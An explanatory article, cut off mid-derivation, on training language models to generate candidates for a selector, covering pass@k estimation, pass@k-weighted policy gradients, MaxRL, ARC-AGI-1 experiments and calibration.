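# Training language models to generate candidates for a selector

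## Sampling many answers and choosing one

In repeated sampling, a language model (the generator) answers one prompt several times, and a separate step (the selector) picks the answer to return. The selector may be a test suite, a proof checker, a second model that grades answers, or a vote. Developers usually train the generator as if each answer stood alone, but they can also train it to work with a selector by rewarding good sets of samples. These aims can conflict because, with a reliable checker, a wrong answer does little harm and a second copy of the same answer adds nothing.

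Given a prompt, the generator produces k candidates, and the selector tests, scores or compares them and returns one. The candidates differ because a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks among them at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens.

An early result on code shows how much performance can depend on the method of selection. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's code-writing model Codex on 164 hand-written Python problems. The best version solved 37.7% of them with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when the selector chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model itself, and 77.5% when the selector chose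 a sample that passed the problem's unit tests. The generator and the number of samples were the same for both selectors, so the 33-point difference comes from the selector.

### Kinds of selector

The most dependable selectors check a candidate against a formal specification. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code, the compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows, except where the proof uses the placeholder "sorry", which closes any open goal without proving it. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if it compiles without placeholders and contains the target statement verbatim. Checking also usually takes much less time than generating. In *Eureka* (2026), a public service in which an open-weight model proposes Lean proofs and a pool of workers checks them, generation takes 86% of the run time and Lean 9%. Unit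 tests for programs are a similar kind of check but offer a weaker guarantee. The Codex benchmark has 7.7 tests per problem on average, and a program can pass all of them and still fail on some other input.

Most prompts have no such checker, so developers train a model to predict how good an answer is and use its score in place of the true reward. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) uses r for the verifier's score and R for the true reward. The selector picks the answer with the highest r, which may not have the highest R. Learned verifiers can also save time where an exact checker exists. The evaluator in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) predicts Lean's verdict on candidate proofs with 87.8% accuracy, at 3.5 candidates per second on one graphics processor. About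 one in eight of its verdicts is wrong, which may be acceptable during training but is harder to accept for a final answer.

Majority voting returns the most common final answer among the samples, so it needs no verifier. In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) split each sample into a chain of reasoning and a final answer, count only the final answers, and break ties at random. This method suits arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, but it hardly works for proofs or programs because two correct candidates seldom match.

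### What pass@k and its relatives measure

Write p for the success probability, the chance that one sample is correct on a given prompt. Pass@1 is simply p, averaged over the prompts of a benchmark. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. All k fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so for a single prompt

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k ,$$

and the benchmark figure is again an average over prompts. A prompt with p = 0.1 has a pass@2 of 0.19 and a pass@10 of 0.65.

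Best-of-N means drawing N samples and returning the one with the highest verifier score. If the verifier is perfect, giving 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, best-of-N returns a correct answer whenever at least one sample is correct. The probability of this is pass@N, also written pass@k. With an imperfect verifier, pass@N is an upper bound, since no selector can return a correct answer that the generator didn't produce. For graded rewards, the matching quantity is max@k, the expected highest reward among k samples.

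Selection in effect creates a new distribution over answers. Suppose a model samples N answers, each with probability p of being correct. With a perfect verifier, selection multiplies the probability of each correct answer by $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$ and that of each wrong answer by $(1-p)^{N-1}$, according to a formula used by Chow and colleagues. At p = 0.1 and N = 7, those factors are about 5.2 and 0.53. Ordinary training improves the model's original distribution, although users receive answers from the new one.

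Unlike pass@k, majority voting depends on how probability is spread across the wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer to a prompt has probability 0.3, one wrong answer has 0.4, and the rest is scattered among other wrong answers. Pass@10 is 0.97, but a majority vote settles on the wrong answer as the number of samples grows. If each wrong answer instead had probability 0.1, pass@10 would be the same, but the vote would settle on the correct answer.

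### Estimating pass@k from a batch

Nobody knows p, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k from samples. The direct way is to draw k samples per problem and record whether any is correct, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues, who took the metric from earlier work by Kulal and others (2019), instead drew n samples with n at least k (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed

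$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

The fraction is the share of all k-sized subsets of the batch that contain only wrong answers. Each subset is a fair trial of whether k draws include a correct answer, so averaging over many subsets reduces the noise without introducing bias. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove the formula unbiased by similar reasoning.

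With n = 8 samples, c = 2 correct and k = 4, there are $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ subsets of four samples, and $\binom{6}{4} = 15$ of them contain no correct answer. The estimate is 1 − 15/70, or 0.786.

Putting the observed success rate, 2/8 = 0.25, into the formula for a single prompt gives 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.684. This method underestimates pass@k on average because pass@k rises more slowly as p grows, so a batch that overstates p raises the estimate less than an equally unlucky batch lowers it. The method also amounts to drawing the four samples with replacement, so the same wrong answer may be drawn twice. Walder and Karkhanis show that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists when n is smaller than k.

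### A theorem prover behind a checker

Pythagoras-Prover, an open family of Lean provers from June 2026, comes close to the textbook arrangement. The model writes complete proofs independently of one another, and Lean checks each one. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American undergraduate competition, Leang and colleagues report 48 problems solved with 32 samples per problem, 59 with 64, 88 with 1,024, and 93 with 2,048. At 1,024 samples, the model wrote roughly 19 million tokens per problem.

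The slow climb implies that the success probability p varies greatly from problem to problem, with a large group at or near zero, where extra samples help very little. If all 672 problems were equally hard, solving 48 with 32 samples would imply a p of about 0.0023, and 2,048 samples would then solve 99% of them, but the actual figure is 14%.

The strongest systems on this benchmark no longer rely on independent sampling. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 670 of the 672 problems in one long run per problem, repeatedly revising its proof in response to Lean's error messages. On five open Erdős problems, the paper found that extending one run can cost less than starting several. When a single run fell short, fresh restarts closed most of the remaining gaps, so the two methods work together. AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's system for research mathematics,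 combines them. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes its basic version, which runs independent agents with no shared state, each revising its own proof against the compiler. A more elaborate version, in which the agents share partial proofs, solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. When the team then ran the basic version on those nine, it solved them all, but at a higher cost on the hardest. Each sample in such a system is a whole working session, and the mathematics of pass@k still applies as long as the sessions are independent.

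### How developers train a generator

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good reference answers and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log \pi(y|x)$, where $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives to the reference answer y on prompt x. The first round of supervised fine-tuning for Pythagoras-Prover used about 800,000 Lean-verified examples.

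Reinforcement learning needs no reference answers, only a reward for whatever the model produces. A policy gradient method samples an answer, obtains its reward r, and moves the weights in the direction

$$r \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x),$$

where θ stands for the weights. An answer with a high reward becomes more probable, and on average the steps follow the gradient of the expected reward. Implementations normally subtract a baseline from r first. As Walder and Karkhanis set out, a baseline that does not depend on the sample in question leaves the average step unchanged, and a good choice makes the individual steps less noisy.

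In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the reward r, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm for RLVR is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which draws a group of samples for each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward, the baseline, from each sample's reward. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight with two correct answers, the average is 0.25, so each correct sample gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25 before the division. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every sample gets zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

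Leang and colleagues trained their prover this way, with eight attempts per problem and a reward only for proofs that compile and match the statement. They kept a problem only if between one and five of the eight attempts succeeded. Each proof was rewarded independently, and the group of eight was used only for comparison, so the update increased p, or pass@1. They then ran the trained prover with 32 or 2,048 samples.

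### Why the best generator depends on the selector

*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy case that shows how that mismatch can matter. Two models each attempt two problems, and each problem has one correct answer. The first model puts all its probability on a single answer to each problem, and is right on one and wrong on the other. Its pass@k is 0.5 for every k, because further samples only repeat the same answers. The second model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 on both problems and puts the other 0.9 on a wrong one. Its pass@1 is only 0.1, but its pass@k is $1-0.9^k$, which is 0.469 at six samples and passes the first model's 0.5 at seven, where it reaches 0.522. At fifty samples it is 0.995.

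This comparison assumes a perfect verifier. If a vote replaces the verifier, the ranking reverses again. With seven samples, the second model needs at least four correct ones to win the vote, which happens with probability about 0.003, while the first model still scores 0.5. Which model is the better generator therefore depends on how the system chooses an answer.

Raising p, the probability that a single sample is correct, on one prompt also raises pass@k for every k. Improving pass@1 can therefore conflict with improving pass@k only when training lowers p on one prompt to raise it on another. The number of samples determines how much each change in p matters. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 increases pass@1 by 0.1 and pass@7 by 0.52. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 also increases pass@1 by 0.1, but it increases pass@7 by only one ten-millionth.

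Real models show the same tension. In the Codex experiments the best temperature for a mid-sized model was 0.2 when one sample counted and 0.8 when a hundred did, with no change to the weights at all. Training can push in the wrong direction too. When Chen, Raventós and their co-authors fine-tuned the open model Llama-3-8B for four passes over a set of competition mathematics problems, pass@1 on held-out problems rose from 4.4% after the first pass to 7.4% after the last, while pass@256 fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. (Cross-entropy would never favour the first toy model on its own training problems, because −log 0 is infinite. The damage shows up on problems that the model has not trained on.)

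### Earlier forms of the idea

Researchers in natural language processing were generating lists of candidates and choosing among them well before large language models. *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking* (Charniak and Johnson, 2005) applied this approach to parsing, the task of recovering a sentence's grammatical tree. The parser listed its 50 most probable trees, and a separate model, the reranker, chose one using more than a million features of the trees. Measured by F-score, which combines precision and recall against a human-annotated tree, the parser's first choice scored 89.7 and the reranker's choice 91.0. A perfect selector would have scored 96.8 with all 50 trees and 91.4 with only the top two, slightly more than the reranker achieved with 50. These results already showed a gap between the best candidate in a list and the one a learned selector chooses,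 though the parser itself was trained in the ordinary way.

The step from there to training the generator for its selector came in computer vision. Guzman-Rivera, Batra and Kohli (2012), in *Multiple Choice Learning*, pointed to systems that show a user several outlines of an object in a photograph, or pass several guesses to a later stage, and noted that developers trained the underlying models to make one prediction. They proposed a loss for the whole set. If $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_M$ are the M predictions and $\ell$ is the error of a single one, the set pays only

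$$\min_m \ell(\hat y_m),$$

the error of its best member. The other members can then hedge, at no cost for being wrong. The loss has an awkward side that the paper acknowledges: once one prediction is right, it is zero whatever the others look like.

To minimise it, they trained M separate predictors by alternating between two steps. Each training example goes to the predictor that currently handles it best, and each predictor then retrains on the examples it received, so the predictors gradually specialise. On image segmentation and on predicting the shape of protein side chains, the resulting sets contained more accurate predictions than those from the usual alternatives. One alternative was to list a single model's most probable outputs, but the segmentations were nearly identical, so a longer list hardly helped.

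Pass@k with a 0/1 reward is the same criterion, since a set of answers succeeds when its best member does. But a language model that answers a prompt k times draws each answer independently from the same distribution, so it cannot assign one approach to the first attempt and another to the second. It can only cover several approaches by spreading probability across them. An objective for the whole set therefore has to work by changing the probabilities of individual answers.

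## How the pass@k objective changes the training signal

Ordinary RLVR raises the success probability p. Training for pass@k raises $1-(1-p)^k$ instead, and the chain rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta p .$$

Here $\nabla_\theta p$ is the gradient of pass@1, the direction that ordinary training follows. Pass@k multiplies it by the weight $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) point out in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that $(1-p)^{k-1}$ is the probability that k − 1 samples all fail. Only in that case does adding a correct sample turn a failed set into a successful one.

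For k = 8, the weight is 7.46 at p = 0.01, about 1 at p = 0.26, 0.06 at p = 0.5, and below one millionth at p = 0.9. A prompt that the model solves once in a hundred attempts therefore counts more than seven times as much as in ordinary training, and a prompt that it solves half the time counts one-sixteenth as much.

The weight is never negative, so on any one prompt pass@k pushes the model in the same direction as pass@1. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, states this as a theorem and concludes that the objective adds no new search direction. This holds for a single prompt, but a training step combines many prompts, and changing their relative weights changes the direction of the total gradient. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the two gradients, averaged over prompts, can point in different directions. Suppose a step raises p from 0.01 to 0.02 on one prompt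 and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.45 on another. Average pass@1 falls by 2 percentage points, while average pass@8 rises by about 3.4.

The weight does not depend on how varied the model's answers are. If a theorem has two quite different proofs and the model finds a correct one with probability 0.2, pass@8 is 0.83 whether the model splits that probability evenly or always writes the same proof. Pass@k training can still preserve variety indirectly. Its updates on a prompt become very small once the model solves it fairly often, which leaves some probability on other answers that ordinary training would keep removing, though those answers may be wrong.

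### Where the signal is strongest

The weight is largest when p is close to zero, but the gradient that it multiplies is very small there. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, write that gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta p = p(1-p)\,(\nabla_S - \nabla_F),$$

where $\nabla_S$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ over correct answers and $\nabla_F$ is its average over wrong ones. Ordinary training therefore has a signal of size p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 1/2. For pass@k the size is $kp(1-p)^k$, which peaks at p = 1/(k + 1), or about 0.11 for k = 8.

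At that peak, the pass@8 signal is 0.35, against 0.10 for ordinary training. At p = 0.01 it is 0.074 against 0.0099, and at p = 0.001 it is 0.008 against 0.001. So pass@8 makes the signal from the hardest prompts almost eight times stronger, but that signal is still very small. Most of the extra learning happens on prompts that the model solves perhaps one time in ten.

### Turning a group of samples into rewards

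In training, an algorithm has to estimate the weight from the samples it has drawn. Walder and Karkhanis do this by extending the subset-counting formula for pass@k to its gradient. With n samples, of which c are correct, they replace the usual rewards of 1 and 0 with

$$r_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k}{n} & \text{if sample } i \text{ is correct,}\\[2ex] \dfrac{k}{n}\left(1-\dbinom{n-1-c}{k-1}\Big/\dbinom{n-1}{k-1}\right) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

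The large bracket is the pass@(k − 1) estimate over the other n − 1 samples.

Each subset of k of the n samples scores 1 if it contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The score of a subset without sample i doesn't depend on that sample, so on average the subset contributes nothing to the sample's update. A fraction k/n of all subsets contain sample i. Each of these scores 1 if sample i is correct; otherwise, it scores 1 only if at least one of its other k − 1 samples is correct.

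With n = 8 and k = 4, a correct sample always receives 0.5. What a wrong sample receives depends on its companions:

| Correct samples in the group | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.357 | 0.143 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When only one of the eight samples is correct, there are 35 ways to group a wrong sample with three of the other seven. The correct sample is in 15 of those groups, so the wrong sample receives 0.5 × 15/35. When six samples are correct, only two are wrong, so every subset of four contains a correct answer and the formula doesn't distinguish right samples from wrong ones.

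Setting k = 1 recovers ordinary training, where a correct sample receives 1/8 and a wrong one receives 0, so the gap is 0.125 regardless of how many samples are correct. The pass@4 gaps are 2.29, 1.14 and 0 times as large. These multiples estimate the weight $4(1-p)^3$ from the other seven samples drawn alongside a wrong one.

The formula rewards a wrong answer for belonging to successful subsets, although it contributed nothing to their success. Over many groups these rewards cancel, so the average update is exactly the pass@k gradient, but they add noise to the update from any one group. For example, when six of the eight samples in a group are correct, the update raises the probability of all eight, including the two wrong ones.

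### Why training is noisy when k equals n

The training signal is noisiest when an algorithm draws exactly k samples, the number the objective refers to. Tang and colleagues studied this case in March 2025, two months before Walder and Karkhanis published their work. The simplest unbiased method gives every sample the reward of the whole set, so if one of eight samples succeeds, all eight receive a reward of 1. The variance of that update grows in proportion to k, whereas in ordinary training, drawing more samples reduces the variance.

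They fix this by subtracting, for each sample, the reward that the set would have earned without it. With right-or-wrong rewards, the result is 1 for a sample that is the only correct answer in its set and 0 for every other sample. This is still unbiased and removes the undeserved rewards, but it leaves very few samples to learn from. A set with two correct answers provides no training signal, because removing either one would not change the set's reward. A set of eight contains exactly one correct answer 39% of the time at p = 1/8, 7% of the time at p = 0.01, and 3% of the time at p = 0.5.

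Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the average of these values, so that with k = 4 a lone success gets +0.75 and each wrong answer gets −0.25. This lowers the variance further but biases the update, which they showed now follows exactly the objective for k − 1 samples, here pass@3. In their experiments on MATH, a set of competition problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and k = 4, both versions did only slightly better than ordinary training.

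Walder and Karkhanis reduce the noise by drawing more than k samples and averaging over all subsets of size k. Sixteen samples contain 1,820 subsets of four, but the counting formula covers them all with very little computation. They then apply Tang and colleagues' subtraction within each subset. A correct sample's reward becomes the share of all subsets in which it is the only correct member, and wrong samples get zero. With eight samples and subsets of four, this share is 0.5 when one sample is correct, 0.286 when two are, and zero when six or more are. The model therefore learns from any group with one to five correct answers, whereas with a single subset of all eight samples it learns only from groups with exactly one.

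This version had the lowest variance of those Walder and Karkhanis compared on a one-dimensional test problem with k = 4. One of the others split the samples into separate groups of four. They also offer a baseline closer to ordinary practice, which subtracts from each sample's reward the average reward the other samples would receive if that sample were absent. As k approaches n, the number of subsets shrinks, reaching one at k = n, and the noise increases again.

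The subset version of the subtraction never gives a sample a negative value, so the values don't average to zero. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose values do average to zero, which is meant to make training steadier. The estimator also covers graded rewards.

### Changing the reward or changing the advantage

Another way to train for pass@k is to leave the reward alone and change the advantage, the number that multiplies each sample's gradient after the baseline is subtracted. Zhipeng Chen and colleagues (2025) rescaled GRPO's advantages so that easy prompts count for less. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the two approaches are equivalent, because any such rescaling amounts to choosing a function of p to maximise.

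Suppose an algorithm multiplies the average gradient of the correct samples by some factor $\omega_+(p)$ and subtracts the average gradient of the wrong ones multiplied by $\omega_-(p)$. In a very large group, the average gradient over correct samples is $\nabla p/p$ and over wrong samples $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. Substituting these shows that the algorithm climbs a function F(p) whose slope is

$$F'(p) = \frac{\omega_+(p)}{p} + \frac{\omega_-(p)}{1-p}.$$

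If the algorithm only subtracts the group average, both factors equal p(1 − p), the slope is 1, and F is p, which is pass@1. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so both factors become $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the slope becomes $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and F becomes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Standard GRPO therefore does not exactly maximise pass@1, because it gives extra weight to prompts where p is near 0 or 1. The method of Zhipeng Chen and colleagues maximises $\tfrac{2}{k}\arcsin\sqrt{\text{pass@}k}$, which increases with pass@k.

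The translation also works in reverse. Given a function F, we estimate p by the share of correct samples $\hat p$ and multiply each centred reward $r-\hat p$ by $F'(\hat p)$. For pass@4 and a group of eight with two correct, the multiplier is $4 \times 0.75^3$, or 1.69, so the centred rewards of +0.75 and −0.25 become +1.27 and −0.42. With six correct, the multiplier is 0.06, so the rewards are small, whereas the subset formula makes them exactly zero.

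That discrepancy limits the equivalence. The estimate $\hat p$ appears in both the multiplier and the centred reward, which biases the update in small groups. Thrampoulidis and colleagues acknowledge the bias and note that ordinary GRPO has it too. Their result also leaves out clipping, which limits how far one GRPO update can move a probability.

Decugis and colleagues use the same idea to sort more than twenty published methods by how much weight each prompt receives and where the baseline is set. In their experiments with models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, the prompt weights shaped how pass@k grew with k. The baseline mainly affected stability and entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Many methods change both, so it is hard to tell which change produced a published gain. For instance, the lone-success rule of Tang and colleagues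 shifts weight to hard prompts, but it also stops lowering the probability of wrong answers and makes the updates smaller overall.

### The link to maximum likelihood

Choosing pass@k means choosing a k, and a developer may not know how many samples users will draw. One option is to train for every k at once. Give pass@k a share of 1/k in the total, so that the weight on a prompt is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\cdot k(1-p)^{k-1} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1}{p}.$$

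Since $\nabla p/p$ is the gradient of log p,

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k .$$

Maximising log p is maximum likelihood, the principle behind supervised fine-tuning, except that p is the total probability of every answer the checker would accept, not just the probability of one reference answer.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) starts from this identity. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of the sum, pass@1. The paper's method, MaxRL, keeps the first T terms, which weights each prompt by $(1-(1-p)^T)/p$. As T grows, this weight approaches 1/p.

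MaxRL uses a simpler method than estimating each pass@k term separately. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of the correct samples and divides by the number of samples n, while MaxRL divides by the number of correct samples. Each prompt with at least one success then contributes one full average over its correct answers, however many it has. A prompt has at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, and the average over correct answers is then $\nabla p/p$ in expectation, so the update has exactly the MaxRL weight with T = n. (The version used in the experiments also subtracts a baseline and skips prompts without a success, which makes T equal to n − 1.) Drawing more samples per prompt therefore changes the training objective, whereas in ordinary training it only reduces noise. *RL2ML* (2026) develops further objectives between reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood that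 keep this exact match between the estimator and the objective.

The table compares the weights. Only the ratios within a column matter, because the learning rate sets the overall scale.

| p | Pass@1 | GRPO | Pass@8 | MaxRL, T = 8 | log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.05 | 7.46 | 7.73 | 100 |
| 0.26 | 1 | 2.28 | 0.97 | 3.50 | 3.85 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.06 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.33 | under 0.001 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

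Pass@8 and MaxRL give the hardest prompts nearly the same weight. Pass@8 almost stops training on the other prompts, while MaxRL still gives them the ordinary weight or more. GRPO's weight first falls as p increases, then rises again as p nears 1. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this rise contributes to the drop in pass@k under GRPO when a dataset has many easy prompts.

The MaxRL experiments used two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics prompts with 16 samples each. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1, and in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, its pass@k was higher than that of both the GRPO model and the untrained base model. With a perfect verifier, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same result. In a smaller test on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems,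 a 360-million-parameter model learned more slowly with MaxRL than with the alternatives at first, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30 passes over the data.

How much to emphasize hard prompts is partly an empirical question. Decugis and colleagues varied the emphasis continuously, using a signal of size $p(1-p)^\alpha$ for a prompt with success rate $p$. Pass@100 was highest when training concentrated on prompts with success rates between 0.25 and 0.4, whereas the exact pass@100 gradient would peak at a much lower rate, $p = 1/101$. The difference probably arises because a group of eight samples at $p = 0.01$ contains no success 92% of the time, so giving such prompts more weight seldom has any effect.

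### Yu's objection

Yu uses this difficulty to argue more generally that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective. When p is near zero, the weight is close to its maximum of k, but the model almost never produces a correct sample, and without one the estimated gradient is zero. The signal therefore usually disappears on the prompts where the model most needs to explore. With p = 0.001 and 16 samples per prompt, only 1.6% of groups contain a correct sample.

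The training signal also disappears as p approaches 1, which happens when training concentrates the model's samples on a solution it has already found. The weight approaches zero and pass@k converges to pass@1, so drawing k samples during training no longer helps. Yu adds that a second correct approach with probability below ε has at most about a kε chance of appearing among k samples, so training keeps reinforcing the approach the model already knows.

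The pass@k objective does lose signal at high p, but whether that is a fault depends on how people will use the model. The loss is acceptable if a reliable verifier checks eight samples, because at least one is very likely to be correct already, but it can lower accuracy if users see only one answer.

Yu's point about low p is harder to dismiss, since pass@k cannot create a signal on a prompt where the model never succeeds. But this doesn't favour pass@1, because ordinary training also gets zero signal from a group without a success. Yu's argument also doesn't settle whether giving more weight to rare successes on other prompts could help the model reach its first success on that prompt.

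### The ARC-AGI-1 experiment

Walder and Karkhanis ran an experiment on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. They used 80% of the easier public puzzles for training and 20% for testing, and drew 16 samples per puzzle. Each run continued until the model had gone 1,000 steps without solving a new training puzzle. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

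The table gives the average results in per cent. "Ever solved" is the share of training puzzles that the model answered correctly at least once during training.

| Model | Training objective | Ever solved | Test pass@1 | Test pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | k = 1 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | k = 4 | 82.3 | 22.0 | 38.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | k = 8 | 84.1 | 26.7 | 44.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | k = n = 16 | 22.0 | 6.0 | 10.2 |
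| Gemma2-9B | k = 1 with entropy bonus | 24.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | k = 1 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | k = 8 | 88.9 | 29.7 | 43.1 |

For Gemma2-9B, changing the objective from k = 1 to k = 8 raised the share of training puzzles ever solved from 12% to 84%, with standard errors below 5 points. It also raised test accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) from 2% to 27%, even though the k = 1 objective trains for pass@1 directly. Llama3.1-8B shows the same pattern.

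This is strong evidence against Yu's practical conclusion that pass@k is unsuitable as an objective because it doesn't help with exploration. An entropy bonus directly encourages exploration by rewarding the model for spreading its probability more evenly. It did far worse here, even though Walder and Karkhanis tried several strengths and reported the best.

The result is consistent with Yu's mathematics, however, because a puzzle with no correct sample still contributed nothing to any update. The gains must have come from puzzles that the model solved occasionally. Giving these more weight presumably taught it something that carried over to puzzles it had never solved. Walder and Karkhanis think better exploration is the likely explanation, but they did not trace how it happened. They also did not isolate the effect of the prompt weights, because their k = 1 run pushed wrong answers down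 while their k = 8 run gave them zero weight. This difference in how wrong answers were treated probably did not cause the gain, since Decugis and colleagues found that reinforcing only successes makes entropy collapse, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

The row for k = n = 16 shows how much the estimator matters. That run used Tang and colleagues' rule, which rewards a correct sample only when the other 15 fail, and solved 22% of the training puzzles. A run using an objective of the same family, estimated from subsets of eight samples, solved almost four times as many.

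The gain was largest where ordinary training had stalled almost at the start, and more modest on other tasks. On MATH, training Gemma2-9B for k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised test pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4% and slightly lowered pass@1.

A later experiment, reported in *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), found no such effect on harder problems. Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems that it had almost never solved in up to 128 attempts each. Pass@k objectives did not increase the number of problems the model could solve within eight attempts, and larger values of k did worse than pass@1. They conclude that pass@k training mainly keeps the model from concentrating too much on problems it can already solve, and cannot start learning on problems where the probability of success is near zero.

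The two experiments used different models and tasks, so no single difference explains the contrast. The simplest reading is that ARC-AGI-1 included enough puzzles that the model solved rarely, but often enough to learn from, while Qu and colleagues had deliberately removed such problems. Problems as hard as theirs are not rare. On DAPO-MATH-17K, a common training set, the same model found a correct answer to fewer than half the problems in 32 attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. Supplying the opening of a human-written solution during training and letting the model finish it did help on the hard problems. Those guided attempts sometimes succeeded, and the model then solved more of the same problems without guidance.

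## Confidence and calibration when many samples will be drawn

Training for pass@k rewards a model for giving some probability to answers that are probably wrong, in case they turn out to be right. The frequency of an answer among the model's samples then becomes a worse guide to whether it is correct. Some systems use that frequency as a measure of confidence, so the choice of k affects their confidence estimates as well as their accuracy.

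Confidence estimates are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. Evaluators usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right has an ECE of 0.30.

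Confidence ratings can have a low ECE without being useful. If a model that is right 60% of the time rated every answer at 60%, its ECE would be zero, but its ratings would not separate right answers from wrong ones. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) points out that ECE can also fall during reinforcement learning just because accuracy rises. The paper therefore adds a second measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

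### Three meanings of confidence

The sampling probability of an answer is the chance that a single sample gives it. A model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so this is the sum of the probabilities of every text that expresses it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) estimated it by drawing 50 responses to each question and grouping those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

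Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. The model generates this number as text, and it need not match the probability of sampling that answer.

The chance that the selected answer is right depends on the whole system, including the number of samples and the selector. With a perfect verifier, it equals pass@k before sampling starts and 1 once the verifier accepts a candidate. (If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong candidates, an accepted answer is less certain.)

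Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can make the model's answer probabilities less calibrated while making its stated confidence better calibrated. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of the answer probabilities rose in all nine model-benchmark pairs, while the ECE of stated confidence fell in six. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, accuracy stayed at 72%, but the ECE of its answer probabilities rose from 0.044 to 0.213 and that of its stated confidence fell from 0.408 to 0.298. A claim that training "improves calibration" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which kind of confidence improved.

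### The best sampling probabilities for two answers

Suppose that exactly one of two answers is right, and that everything the model has learned supports A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Call these figures its beliefs. The model samples A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q, and a perfect verifier checks k samples. If A is right, all k samples miss it with probability $(1-q)^k$. If B is right, they all miss it with probability $q^k$. Therefore

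$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - 0.6\,(1-q)^k - 0.4\,q^k .$$

For k = 1 this is 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1, so the model should always answer A. For larger k, setting the derivative to zero gives $0.6(1-q)^{k-1} = 0.4\,q^{k-1}$, or

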